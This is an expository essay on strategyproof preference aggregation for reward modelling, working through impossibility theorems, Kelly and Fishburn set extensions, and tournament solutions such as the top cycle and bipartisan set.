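### What strategyproofness costs in reward modelling

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show how much reward strategyproof training can lose. They judge a policy by the average reward it gives to the $k$ raters. In their worst case, the best policy has an average reward of about 1, and any strategyproof method falls short of it by at least $(k-1)/k$. As a ratio, the method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average.

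With five raters, the loss is four fifths. Suppose rater 1 is the dictator, $a$ is his favourite, and he likes the compromise $b$ almost as much.

| Response | Reward to rater 1 | Reward to each of the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $b$ | 0.99 | 1 | 0.998 |

The dictatorship returns $a$, with a loss of 0.798. The loss approaches 0.8 as rater 1's reward for $b$ approaches 1. Choosing $b$ would reduce his reward only slightly and give each of the others the largest possible gain, but the rule depends only on his favourite.

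The theorem also permits rules with two possible winners, and these can do even worse. Suppose there are at least four responses and the rule can return only $a$ or $b$. If all the raters agree that $c$ is worth 1, $d$ almost 1 and everything else almost nothing, the rule loses nearly all the reward.

To prove that every strategyproof method has one of these defects, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn a training method into a voting rule. Given a strict ranking of $m$ responses from each of $k$ voters, they construct a training problem with one prompt, the $m$ responses as candidates and one rater for each voter. A rater's reward is 1 for the response his voter ranks first, $1-\delta$ for the second and $\delta(m-j)$ for the response in any later place $j$, where $\delta$ is a tiny positive number. The winner of the vote is the response that the training method produces. The rewards preserve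 each voter's ranking, so if no rater can gain by misreporting, no voter can either. Now suppose that the method always lost less than $(k-1)/k$. Then the voting rule could not be a dictatorship, because of the case in the table, and it would need at least three possible winners, because of the case in which everyone agrees. By the theorem, no strategyproof voting rule can have both properties.

The argument so far covers methods that settle on one response, but a method may also use chance or train a policy that varies its responses. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) showed that strategyproof rules that turn rankings into probabilities are mixtures of rules that only one person can influence and rules that choose between two fixed alternatives. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a later version of this result to argue that their bound also holds for randomised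 policies.

Their hard case for such policies has more responses than raters. With a hundred raters and four responses, a developer could ignore the labels and pick a response uniformly at random. Raters can't game this policy, and if rewards are never negative, it achieves on average at least a quarter of the best possible reward, rather than the hundredth that a factor of $k$ would suggest. That factor is therefore a fair warning for a handful of raters choosing among many responses, but it greatly overstates the necessary loss for a large pool choosing among a few.

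Real disagreements may also not resemble this worst case. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated people's rewards from their choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses (the last from 2,387 annotators). They then calculated how well people would fare under a random dictatorship, a strategyproof rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. In all four settings, the rule lost only a limited share of the best attainable total reward, because the data did not contain the extreme pattern behind the worst cases, in which a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. Some of the annotators still fared worse than they would have under a model that chose at random.

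### Which rankings the proof allows

The conversion from training to voting works only if the invented raters can hold any strict ranking. Kleine Buening and colleagues ensure this by giving each response its own feature, so that a rater's weight on the feature is his reward for that response. Real responses share features, which sometimes rules out most rankings. Suppose responses differed only in length and each rater's reward was his weight multiplied by the length. Everyone would then favour either the longest response or the shortest, and a majority vote between those two would be strategyproof.

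Shared features restrict the ranking of a short list much less in a large model, which may represent each response with thousands of numbers. If the representations of 20 responses are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the model's weights can be chosen to produce any 20 rewards, and so any ranking. A useful restriction would have to come from what people want, because the reward model's linear form does not supply one.

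The best-known restriction of this kind is single-peakedness. Each rater has an ideal length and likes responses less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of raters, the developers can return the median of the raters' favourites. A rater whose favourite is shorter than the median can change the result only by claiming a favourite longer than the median, which makes the result even longer. But a rater who likes both one-line responses and full treatments, and dislikes anything in between, does not have single-peaked preferences.

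Responses also differ in qualities other than length, such as formality. The developers can take a separate median for each quality if a rater's ideal length does not depend on how formal the response is. Even a slight dependence can remove the protection against gaming. The economists Kim Border and James Jordan proved that, for a standard family of preferences over several qualities, once such interactions are possible, the only strategyproof single-valued rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships.

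The median-based method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose needs a similar kind of independence. They assume that developers can set the average level of each feature without affecting the others, so that the attainable combinations fill a box. This assumption fails in their own hard case, where every response has its own feature. The average level of a feature is then the share of the output that its response receives, and because the shares add up to one, raising one means lowering another. The impossibility result and the median method therefore apply to different problems, and a developer would have to check which one his own resembles.

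Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and point out that this smaller set of preferences allows more strategyproof rules. They evaluate a model on many choices between two responses and hold a separate vote on each, which extends the case of two possible winners to a whole model. This method would not settle a single choice among three responses, because majority votes on the three pairs can form a cycle.

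### The remaining ways out

A developer can avoid the theorem by limiting each decision to two options, assuming that raters' preferences are restricted, introducing chance, or paying raters so that honesty is profitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves a similar impossibility for rules that produce a ranking instead of one winner, as reward models do by scoring every response. Lederer assumes that a person prefers one collective ranking to another if it disagrees with their own on fewer pairs, and calls a rule unanimous if it places $x$ above $y$ whenever everyone does. With three alternatives, some anonymous and unanimous rules are strategyproof. None is with five or more alternatives and an even number of people, or with four alternatives and a number of people that is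 a multiple of four.

A computer search established the smallest cases of Lederer's theorem. The shortest proof he found involves about 200 profiles, so he had a proof-checking program verify the whole result. He also measured how much a liar can gain. The Borda count, which the Bradley-Terry fit follows under idealised conditions, does badly on this measure, because a person whose honest report produces the exact reverse of his own ranking can sometimes get a better ranking by lying. Lederer observes that most earlier attempts to escape the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem led to stronger impossibility theorems, with restrictions on preferences as the exception.

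That verdict includes attempts to use sets of winners, but whether those can be gamed depends on how one compares sets. Grossi gives an example with three people whose rankings are $a \succ b \succ c$, $b \succ a \succ c$ and $c \succ b \succ a$. Under plurality voting, where the alternative with the most first places wins, all three alternatives tie. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, $a$ wins, which is the worst result for the third person, and he can make $b$ win by falsely ranking it first. Without the tie-break, the rule returns $\{a,b,c\}$ if he votes honestly and $\{b\}$ if he lies. Lying would give up a chance of $c$ to avoid a risk of $a$, and his ranking alone does not determine whether that is an improvement.

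## Kelly's weaker test for rules that return a set

In Grossi's example, the third person ranks $c \succ b \succ a$ and can turn $\{a,b,c\}$ into $\{b\}$ by lying. Whether he should lie depends on how he ranks sets.

Asking raters to rank sets is impractical, since three responses have seven non-empty subsets and 20 responses have more than a million. Theorists instead infer what they can about preferences over sets from the ranking of single responses, using a rule called a preference extension. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and Brill assume that someone will eventually pick one member of the set by a procedure outside the voter's control. A voter who ranks $a \succ b \succ c$ then surely prefers $\{a\}$ to $\{b,c\}$, but whether he prefers $\{a,b\}$ to $\{a,b,c\}$ depends on what he knows about that procedure.

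### Which sets Kelly's extension compares

The extension now named after Kelly comes from Kelly (1977), *Strategy-Proofness and Social Choice Functions without Singlevaluedness*. For a rater with the weak preference $\succsim$, it ranks a set $X$ at least as high as a set $Y$ when

$$X \succsim^K Y \iff x \succsim y \ \text{ for every } x \in X \text{ and every } y \in Y.$$

The rater strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$, written $X \succ^K Y$, if he ranks every $x \in X$ at least as high as every $y \in Y$, and $x \succ y$ for at least one such pair. A rule is Kelly-strategyproof if no rater, on any profile, can misreport his ranking and thereby replace $Y$, the set chosen when he reports honestly, with a set $X$ such that $X \succ^K Y$ according to his true ranking.

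For a rater who ranks $a \succ b \succ c$, five of the seven sets form a chain:

$$\{a\} \succ^K \{a,b\} \succ^K \{b\} \succ^K \{b,c\} \succ^K \{c\}.$$

Each set in the chain ranks above every set to its right, which gives ten ranked pairs. The other two sets, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$, rank below $\{a\}$ and above $\{c\}$, which adds four more, for a total of 14 of the 21 pairs. The extension does not compare $\{a,c\}$ with $\{a,b,c\}$, or either of them with $\{a,b\}$, $\{b\}$ or $\{b,c\}$.

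So the lie in Grossi's example does not count as a manipulation, because $\{b\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$ are not comparable. Plurality voting still fails Kelly's test on another profile. If we add a second copy of each of the first two people, $a$ and $b$ have two first places each and $c$ has one. The person who ranks $c \succ b \succ a$ now gets $\{a,b\}$ if he is honest and $\{b\}$ if he falsely ranks $b$ first. He gains by lying, because $b$ is at least as good for him as either member of $\{a,b\}$ and better than $a$.

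The Borda count fails too. In the earlier example with 18 labels, rater 3's lie changed the sole winner from $a$ to $b$, which he preferred, and this is a gain for him under any reasonable way of comparing sets. Taking the top scorer from a Bradley-Terry fit therefore fails even this lenient test when the fit follows the Borda count.

### What the rater does not know

Kelly's test assumes that the rater knows nothing about the tie-break, so the rater cannot count on the tie-break to be fair or even consistent from one set to the next. This assumption can be plausible. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, give the example of the 1824 US presidential election, which the House of Representatives had to decide and whose result surprised some voters more than others.

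The same idea has an exact statement in terms of lotteries. Suppose a lottery picks $x$ from $X$ with probability $p(x)$, another picks $y$ from $Y$ with probability $q(y)$, and every member of each set has a positive chance. Let $u$ be any utility function that agrees with the rater's ranking. The gain in expected utility from having $X$ instead of $Y$ is

$$\sum_{x \in X} p(x)u(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} q(y)u(y) = \sum_{x \in X}\sum_{y \in Y} p(x)\,q(y)\,\big(u(x)-u(y)\big).$$

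If $X \succ^K Y$, no term on the right is negative and at least one is positive, so the rater gains whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If some $x$ in $X is worse than some $y$ in $Y$, the rater would lose when the first lottery almost always picks $x$ and the second almost always picks $y$. Hence $X \succ^K Y$ holds exactly when every such lottery over $X$ gives a higher expected utility than every such lottery over $Y$, for every utility function consistent with the ranking. Brandt and colleagues use this equivalence to justify the definition in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*.

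A Kelly-strategyproof rule therefore rules out only lies that are sure to improve the rater's expected result. A rater who turns $\{a,b\}$ into $\{a\}$ makes such a gain, even though the lottery might have given him $a$ anyway. Nehring (2000), in *Monotonicity implies generalized strategy-proofness for correspondences*, uses a still more lenient test, which counts a lie only if every member of the new set is strictly better than every member of the old one. Under this test, the ranking $a \succ b \succ c$ gives only five comparable pairs of sets.

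A rule can pass Kelly's test and still allow lies that are likely, but not certain, to help the person telling them. If the person in Grossi's example suspects that the developers will pick $a$ from $\{a,b,c\}$, he has a strong reason to lie and get $\{b\}$. The test doesn't count this lie as manipulation because his reason for it depends on what he believes the developers will pick.

A rule can also pass by returning large sets. Brandt notes that, with strict rankings, any rule whose choice sets always contain more than $m/2 + 1$ of the $m$ responses is Kelly-strategyproof. With 20 responses, that means at least 12. Any two sets of 12 share at least four responses, and two shared responses are enough to make the sets incomparable, because the new set contains the worse of the two and the old set contains the better, so even a rule that returned the 12 responses with the lowest Borda counts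 would pass.

Kelly's test also depends on the rater not knowing how one response is chosen from the set. If he knows a fixed method for choosing it, the rule has a single winner from his point of view, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

### A chairman with an unknown ranking

Suppose the rater also knows that a chairman will pick the final response using his own strict ranking, which the rater has never seen. If the chairman would pick $a$ from $\{a,b,c\}$, he would also pick $a$ from $\{a,b\}$, because removing $c$ does not change how he ranks $a$ and $b$. Kelly's extension also allows for a tie-break that switches from $a$ to $b$ when $c$ is removed.

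The extension named after Peter Fishburn, who worked on decision theory, fits the case of the chairman. Where $X \setminus Y$ is the set of responses in $X$ but not in $Y$,

$$X \succsim^F Y \iff X\setminus Y \succsim^K Y \ \text{ and } \ X \succsim^K Y \setminus X,$$

and a comparison with an empty set holds automatically. In words, every response that a lie adds must be at least as good as everything in the old set, and every response that it removes must be no better than anything in the new set. The preference is strict if at least one of these comparisons is strict. For the ranking $a \succ b \succ c$, this puts $\{a,b\}$ above $\{a,b,c\}$, and $\{a,b,c\}$ above $\{b,c\}$, in addition to Kelly's 14 comparisons. More comparable pairs mean more ways to gain by lying, so Fishburn-strategyproofness is harder to achieve.

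Feldman (1979), in *Manipulation and the Pareto Rule*, separates the two tests with a two-person example for the Pareto rule, which returns every Pareto-optimal response. The question of why the sky is blue again has three responses: the two-sentence answer $a$, the orderly physics $b$ and the muddled physics $c$. Rater 1 stops reading after two sentences, and rater 2 wants the physics in any order.

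| | True ranking | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | $a \succ b \sim c$ | $a \succ b \succ c$ |
| Rater 2 | $b \sim c \succ a$ | $b \sim c \succ a$ |

Under the true rankings, no response dominates another, so the Pareto rule returns $\{a,b,c\}$. If rater 1 pretends to prefer $b$ to $c$, then $b$ dominates $c$ and the rule returns $\{a,b\}$.

Rater 1 has not gained under Kelly's extension, because an unknown method might have picked $a$ from the three responses and might pick $b$ from the two. He has gained under Fishburn's extension, because lying might help him and cannot hurt him. If the chairman ranks $c \succ a \succ b$, the lie changes the final response from $c$ to $a$. With any other ranking, the chairman picks the same response as before or replaces $c$ with $b$, which rater 1 likes equally well. The Pareto rule is therefore not Fishburn-strategyproof, but it is Kelly-strategyproof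 on every profile, with or without ties.

The lie in this example breaks a tie in rater 1's own ranking. Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018) point out in *Voting with Ties* that the Pareto rule also passes Fishburn's test when rankings are strict. But they prove that once ties are allowed, no anonymous and Pareto-optimal rule passes it when there are at least three raters and three responses.

Developers might prefer to draw from the set with equal chances and say so. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) cites the usual argument for such draws, that people find them easier to understand and to carry out. But a rater who knows the draw is even can be sure of gaining from more lies than one who knows only that a chairman will choose. In Feldman's example, the lie raises the chance of $a$ from a third to a half. In his second example, which has no ties, rater 1 ranks $a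 \succ b \succ c \succ d$ and rater 2 ranks $d \succ c \succ a \succ b$. The Pareto rule returns $\{a,c,d\}$. If rater 1 reports $b \succ a \succ d \succ c$, it returns $\{a,b,d\}$. In an even draw, the lie swaps a one-third chance of $c$ for a one-third chance of $b$, which rater 1 prefers however strongly he feels about each response. But a chairman who ranked $b$ first and $a$ second would then pick $b$ instead of $a$, leaving rater 1 worse off, so the lie does not count under Fishburn's test.

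### Optimists and pessimists

Other tests assume that the rater has a fixed attitude instead of being uncertain. An optimist compares two sets by their best members, and a pessimist by their worst. For a rater who ranks $a \succ b \succ c$, the table gives the preferred set in each of the seven pairs that Kelly's extension leaves undecided. A dash means that the ranking alone does not determine a preference. In the column for an even draw, one set is preferred only if its expected utility is higher under every utility function consistent with the ranking.

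| Pair | Unknown chairman | Even draw | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ | equal | $\{a,b\}$ |
| $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{b,c\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ | equal |
| $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ | — | $\{a,b\}$ | equal | $\{a,b\}$ |
| $\{a,c\}$, $\{b,c\}$ | — | $\{a,c\}$ | $\{a,c\}$ | equal |
| $\{b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ | — | — | $\{a,c\}$ | $\{b\}$ |
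| $\{b\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$ | — | — | $\{a,b,c\}$ | $\{b\}$ |
| $\{a,c\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$ | — | — | equal | equal |

The last three pairs remain undecided under an even draw because each depends on whether the rater values $b$ more or less than the average of $a$ and $c$.

The Duggan-Schwartz theorem concerns rules that neither an optimist nor a pessimist can manipulate. Ianovski (2016), in *Two Statements of the Duggan-Schwartz Theorem*, gives its best-known form, due to Alan Taylor. Suppose that rankings are strict, there are at least three responses, and each response is the sole winner on some profile. If no optimist or pessimist can gain by lying, then some rater is a nominator, meaning that his favourite is always in the choice set.

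This is a milder conclusion than dictatorship, since the choice set may also contain other responses. But if an anonymous rule makes one rater a nominator, it must make every rater a nominator. With a thousand raters, a response that 999 rank last would stay in the choice set if the remaining rater ranked it first.

Duggan and Schwartz had reached the result by treating each set as a lottery over its members. They count a lie as a manipulation if, whatever chances the rater assigns to the members of the sets that honesty and lying would produce, some utilities consistent with his ranking make the lie profitable. Suppose a rater ranks $a \succ b \succ c$ and can turn $\{b\}$ into $\{a,c\}$. Even if he thinks $a$ has only a 1% chance, he gains if $b$ is worth 1 to him, $c$ 0 and $a$ more than 100. A rater who can turn $\{a,c\}$ into $\{b\}$ also counts as a manipulator, because he might dislike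 $c$ enough to give up the chance of $a$.

Ianovski proves that this test is equivalent to the one with optimists and pessimists. If a lie improves the best member of the set, a rater with a high enough utility for the new best member gains from lying, however small the positive probability of that member. If a lie improves the worst member, the same is true of a rater with a low enough utility for the old worst member. Conversely, a rater who expects the best and the worst member with probability one half each can gain only if one of the two improves.

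Kelly's test differs in that the lie must benefit the voter for *every* utility function as well as for every pair of lotteries. Duggan and Schwartz observe that their impossibility result no longer holds under this requirement. Their counterexample, for three people and three alternatives, is the rule that returns the Condorcet winner alone if there is one and all three alternatives otherwise. On Grossi's profile, with rankings $a \succ b \succ c$, $b \succ a \succ c$ and $c \succ b \succ a$, it returns $\{b\}$. If the first person reports $a \succ c \succ b$ instead, the majority preferences form a cycle and the rule returns $\{a,b,c\}$. An optimist would prefer this result because $a$ is now possible, but it is not a gain by Kelly's standard because $c$ is possible too.

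Feldman showed that the Pareto rule passes the tests for optimists and pessimists, even with ties. This is consistent with the Duggan-Schwartz theorem because every rater is a nominator under the Pareto rule. So when ties are allowed, a rule can pass both tests and still fail Fishburn's. With strict rankings, any rule that passes both also passes Fishburn's, because any gain in Fishburn's sense improves either the best or the worst member of the set.

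### The impossibility results of 1977

In 1977, Kelly used his test to prove an impossibility result, not to show that voting could be safe from manipulation. Barberà independently proved another that year, using an even weaker way of comparing sets. Both assumed that the choice set comes from a collective preference relation, which specifies for each pair of responses whether one beats the other. Such a rule, called rationalizable, returns from any list the responses that nothing else on the list beats. It is quasi-transitively rationalizable if "beats" is also transitive, so that $a$ beats $c$ whenever $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$. Ties need not be transitive.

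Brandt summarises the theorems as showing that every non-trivial rule of this kind is manipulable in Kelly's sense. In Feldman's version of the conclusion, the rules that escape manipulation are weakly dictatorial. In this literature that usually means that some person has a veto, so nothing he likes less than his favourite can beat it.

The assumption comes close to creating vetoes even if no rater lies. Suppose four raters have strict rankings, and one response beats another when at least three of them prefer it. Two raters report $a \succ b \succ c$, one reports $b \succ c \succ a$ and one reports $c \succ a \succ b$. Then $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each by three to one, but only two raters prefer $a$ to $c$, so "beats" is not transitive. Similar profiles break transitivity for every majority threshold short of unanimity, and under unanimity any single rater can stop one response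 from beating another. The economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein studied such consequences in 1972, and Brandt and colleagues call the assumption almost prohibitive on its own.

Kelly similarly thought one could plausibly read his theorem as "part of a critique of the regularity conditions", meaning rationalizability, rather than as proof that every reasonable rule can be manipulated. Later impossibility theorems replaced rationalizability with weaker conditions, but most familiar voting rules violate those too.

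A reward model's choices are always rationalizable, because its scores put all the responses in one order and the highest scorers on any list are the responses that nothing else on the list beats. A rule that gives up rationalizability therefore chooses sets that no such order could produce, even though training later requires a score.

In 1977, Barberà called it "an open question" whether a rule that is not rationalizable could avoid manipulation and still always return at least one alternative. Kelly also left open how much more than the absence of a dictator one could require, such as a more equal distribution of power, before reaching another impossibility.

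## What the weaker test allows when every ranking is strict

Rules that are not rationalizable can avoid manipulation in Kelly's sense, as Brandt proved, provided that every ranking is strict. Economists already knew that the Pareto rule and a few others pass Kelly's test, but those rules often return much of the list. Brandt's theorem also covers more selective rules that are anonymous, neutral and Pareto-optimal. Several are Condorcet extensions, which return the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one. (With three or more responses, every Condorcet extension fails the test once raters may report ties.)

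### The circular profile

In the circular version of the sky example, raters 1, 2 and 3 report $a \succ b \succ c$, $b \succ c \succ a$ and $c \succ a \succ b$, so $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$.

The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. No single response or pair qualifies here, so the top cycle is $\{a,b,c\}$.

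Rater 3 wants $c$ to win alone, but raters 1 and 2 both prefer $b$ to $c$, so nothing he reports can make $c$ beat $b$. Raters 1 and 2 split on the other two pairs, so he has the deciding vote on both. His six possible reports lead to three results.

| Rater 3's report | Top cycle |
|---|---|
| $c \succ a \succ b$ (honest) | $\{a,b,c\}$ |
| $a \succ c \succ b$ or $a \succ b \succ c$ | $\{a\}$ |
| $c \succ b \succ a$, $b \succ c \succ a$ or $b \succ a \succ c$ | $\{b\}$ |

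He has no reason to aim for $\{b\}$, his last choice. Reporting $a \succ c \succ b$ gets him $\{a\}$, but under Kelly's extension $\{a\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$ are incomparable for him, so this lie does not count as a manipulation. He might well tell it anyway if he knew the developers would draw one of the three at random.

### Set-monotonicity

Checking every report is feasible for three raters and three responses, but not for a rule in general. Brandt's theorem replaces that check with a condition called set-monotonicity. A rule is set-monotonic if the choice set stays the same whenever a rater swaps a response outside the choice set with the response directly below it.

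Maskin-monotonicity, applied to sets, instead requires each winner to stay in the choice set as long as nothing overtakes it. The top cycle violates this condition on the circular profile. When rater 3 switches from $c \succ a \succ b$ to $a \succ c \succ b$, nothing overtakes $b$, which is last in both rankings, yet $b$ drops out of the choice set. Set-monotonicity allows this because rater 3 moved down $c$, which was a winner.

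When a losing response moves down, set-monotonicity requires that the old winners stay, as Maskin's condition does, and also that no new ones are added. Suppose a rule has one rater, who may submit only two rankings, and returns $\{c\}$ for $a \succ b \succ c$ and $\{b,c\}$ for $b \succ a \succ c$. This rule is Maskin-monotonic but not set-monotonic, since moving the loser $a$ down adds $b$ to the winners. Neither condition implies the other in general, but they coincide for single-valued rules. Brandt's theorem therefore extends one direction of Muller and Satterthwaite's result to set-valued rules.

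### Why no lie is sure to pay

The proof begins by extending set-monotonicity from single swaps to larger changes. Suppose a rater rearranges his ranking without moving any response from below a winner to above it. He can reach the new ranking by swapping neighbours one pair at a time, using only pairs that the new ranking puts in the opposite order. The response that moves down in each swap must be a loser, because no response overtakes a winner. Each swap therefore leaves the choice set unchanged, and so does the whole rearrangement.

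Suppose that a rater can gain by lying under a set-monotonic rule. His honest ranking $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$ gives $\{b,c\}$, and his false report $d \succ b \succ c \succ a$ gives $\{a,b\}$. He gains by Kelly's standard because he likes each of $a$ and $b$ at least as much as each of $b$ and $c$, and likes $a$ strictly more than either $b$ or $c$.

Brandt combines the two rankings into a third. He finds the member of the new set that is lowest in the rater's honest ranking, here $b$, and divides the honest ranking just below it. The responses above the division, $a$ and $b$, go on top in the order of the false report, and those below it, $c$ and $d$, go underneath in their honest order. The result is $b \succ a \succ c \succ d$.

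Switching from the honest ranking to this one only moves $a$ down, and $a$ was a loser, so the choice set must still be $\{b,c\}$. Switching from the false report to this one only moves $c$ and $d$ down, and both were losers under that report, so the choice set must still be $\{a,b\}$. The rule cannot return both sets for the same ranking, so the profitable lie cannot exist.

The construction works for any lie that counts as a manipulation under Kelly's test. The honest winners must all rank at or below the new set's worst member, which is the dividing response, or the new set would not be an improvement. No response overtakes them, because the order below the line is the honest one. The new winners are all above the line, where the order follows the false report, and every other response goes beneath them.

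The theorem also covers groups, because when several raters lie together, each can combine his two rankings in the same way. No group of campaigners, however large, can coordinate its labels to get a set that every member prefers by Kelly's standard. The theorem does not rule out a group lie that benefits some members at the expense of others, which could happen if a campaign's leaders paid people to label for them.

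Raters can also try to influence the result by refusing to label. For rules that depend only on majority margins, Brandt points out that any gain from abstaining could be turned into a gain from misreporting. Kelly-strategyproof rules of this kind therefore give raters no sure gain from abstaining.

### How the rules choose their sets

Brandt gives a sufficient condition that identifies many set-monotonic rules. A rule is set-monotonic if moving a winner up never makes it lose and deleting losers never changes the choice set. Suppose a rater moves a loser $y$ down. It must still lose, since otherwise moving it back up would turn a winner into a loser. Deleting $y$ therefore changes neither the original choice set nor the new one. The rankings that remain are identical in both profiles, so the two choice sets are equal.

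The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set all meet these two conditions. They use only the winner of each pairwise contest, which a developer can determine from pooled labels if every rater has labelled every pair. The examples below assume an odd number of raters, so no contest ends in a tie.

**The top cycle** can be very inclusive. Suppose three raters rank four responses as follows.

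| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$ |
| 2 | $b \succ c \succ d \succ a$ |
| 3 | $d \succ a \succ b \succ c$ |

Each response beats those after it in the alphabet, except that $d$ beats $a$. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein use this pattern of majorities to compare rules in *Tournament Solutions*. A response belongs to the top cycle if it can reach every other response through a chain of wins. Since $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $d$ and $d$ beats $a$, all four belong to it. But every rater prefers $b$ to $c$, so the top cycle is not Pareto-optimal.

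**The uncovered set** contains the responses that no other response covers. One response covers another if it beats that response and everything that response beats. Here $b$ covers $c$, because $b$ beats both $c$ and $d$, and $d$ is the only response $c$ beats. The uncovered set is therefore $\{a,b,d\}$. Brandt and Geist (2014) proved in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving* that a rule that depends only on which response wins each contest, and treats responses alike, is Pareto-optimal exactly when it never returns a covered response.

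**The minimal covering set** can be smaller than the uncovered set because it ignores wins over losers. It is the smallest set such that, if we add any single outsider, some member covers that outsider within the enlarged set. Suppose there are five responses, and each beats those after it in the alphabet, except that $d$ beats $a$ and $e$ beats $b$. The uncovered set is $\{a,b,c,d\}$. Response $b$ does not cover $c$, because $c$ beats $e$ and $b$ does not. But $e$ is a loser, since $a$ covers it. The minimal covering set is $\{a,b,d\}$, because $b$ covers $c$ if we add only $c$, and $a$ covers $e$ if we add only $e$.

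The same example shows that the uncovered set is not set-monotonic. If a rater moves the loser $e$ below $b$ and this makes $b$ beat $e$, then $b$ covers $c$ and $c$ drops out of the set. The uncovered set still passes Kelly's test because it always contains the minimal covering set, and the two rules return a single response on exactly the same profiles. A lie that improved the uncovered set by Kelly's standard would also improve the minimal covering set, which Brandt's theorem rules out.

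**The bipartisan set** contains every response that has a positive probability of being named under the best strategy in a two-player game. Each player names a response without seeing the other's choice, and a player whose response beats the other's wins a point from them. On the circular profile this game is rock-paper-scissors, and the best strategy is to name each response a third of the time.

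The bipartisan set can be smaller than the minimal covering set. Seedig (2014), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, gives an example with six responses. Within a group of five, each response beats two others and loses to two. The sixth response beats two of the five and loses to three. It would lose more often than it won against an even mix of the five, so it is not in the bipartisan set. But none of the five covers it, and the minimal covering set contains all six.

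**The essential set** uses the same game but with the majority margin as the payoff, so a large victory counts for more than a narrow one. Brandt and colleagues include it among the rules that pass Kelly's test when rankings are strict.

The Pareto rule and the omninomination rule, which returns every response that some rater ranks first, are also set-monotonic. Both return $\{a,b,d\}$ for the three raters and four responses above. The omninomination rule requires each rater's favourite, which pooled counts do not record.

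Brandt mentions two further advantages of the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. Deleting losers doesn't affect the outcome, so a developer cannot change it by adding or dropping responses that lose anyway. Both rules also strongly resist clones, which are responses that perform the same against every other response, as rewordings of one answer might. Under the Borda count, both losing responses and clones can affect the outcome.

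### Rules that fail

Many familiar rules besides plurality and the Borda count fail Kelly's test with strict rankings. In *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021), Brandt and Lederer give a single profile on which many of them fail. Two raters rank $a \succ b \succ c$, two rank $c \succ a \succ b$, and rater 5 ranks $b \succ c \succ a$ but reports $c \succ b \succ a$.

| Rule | Rater 5 honest | Rater 5 lying | Sure gain for rater 5? |
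|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | $\{a,c\}$ | $\{c\}$ | yes |
| Borda count | $\{a\}$ | $\{a,c\}$ | yes |
| Top cycle | $\{a,b,c\}$ | $\{c\}$ | no |

Under plurality and the Borda count, rater 5 gives up on $b$, which could not win, to help $c$ against $a$. Under the top cycle, $b$ could win, and he would have to give up that chance. The uncovered, minimal covering, bipartisan and essential sets give the same results as the top cycle here. Kemeny's rule, which selects the collective ranking that disagrees with the raters on the fewest pairs and returns its top response, changes from $\{a,c\}$ to $\{c\}$ and so fails the test.

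Copeland's rule returns the responses that win the most pairwise contests. It is a Condorcet extension and uses the same information as the top cycle, but it also fails the test. Suppose each of five responses beats those after it in the alphabet, except that $e$ beats $a$. Then $a$ and $b$ have three wins each, $c$ has two, and $d$ and $e$ have one each, so the rule returns $\{a,b\}$. Suppose also that $b$ beats $e$ by a single vote and that one rater ranks $a \succ b \succ e \succ c \succ d$. If he swaps $b$ and $e$ in his report, $b$ falls to two wins, $e$ rises to two, and $a$ wins alone. Brandt and Geist show how to construct rankings for the other raters that produce such a situation.

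As in the example with 18 labels, the rater uses a response that cannot win to take a win away from a rival. Reversing this change moves the loser $e$ down and brings $b$ into the choice set, which cannot happen under a set-monotonic rule.

### How selective the rules are

The mathematical results on how far these rules narrow the choice look discouraging. If a fair coin decided every pairwise contest, the top cycle, the uncovered set and the minimal covering set would almost certainly return every alternative if there were enough of them. The bipartisan set would return half of them on average.

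Coin tosses are a poor model of real preferences, but Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, obtained similar results for the top cycle and the uncovered set with much more lopsided contests. Each contest can have its own odds, as long as the results are independent and the weaker response always has some minimum chance of winning. This minimum can shrink as the number of responses, $m$, grows. The top cycle still almost certainly returns every response if the minimum shrinks more slowly than $1/m$, and the uncovered set does so if the minimum shrinks more slowly than $\sqrt{\log m / m}$.

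When coin tosses decide the contests, no rule in a large class, the stable rules, can return less than half the list on average. A rule is stable if deleting losers never changes the choice set and if merging two lists with the same choice set leaves that choice set unchanged. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) pairs each possible pattern of contest results with the pattern that reverses every result involving $a$, and proves that a stable rule must return $a$ in at least one of the two. The same holds for every other response, so each response wins in at least half of all patterns. The bipartisan set returns $a$ in exactly one pattern of each pair, so no stable rule is more selective on average.

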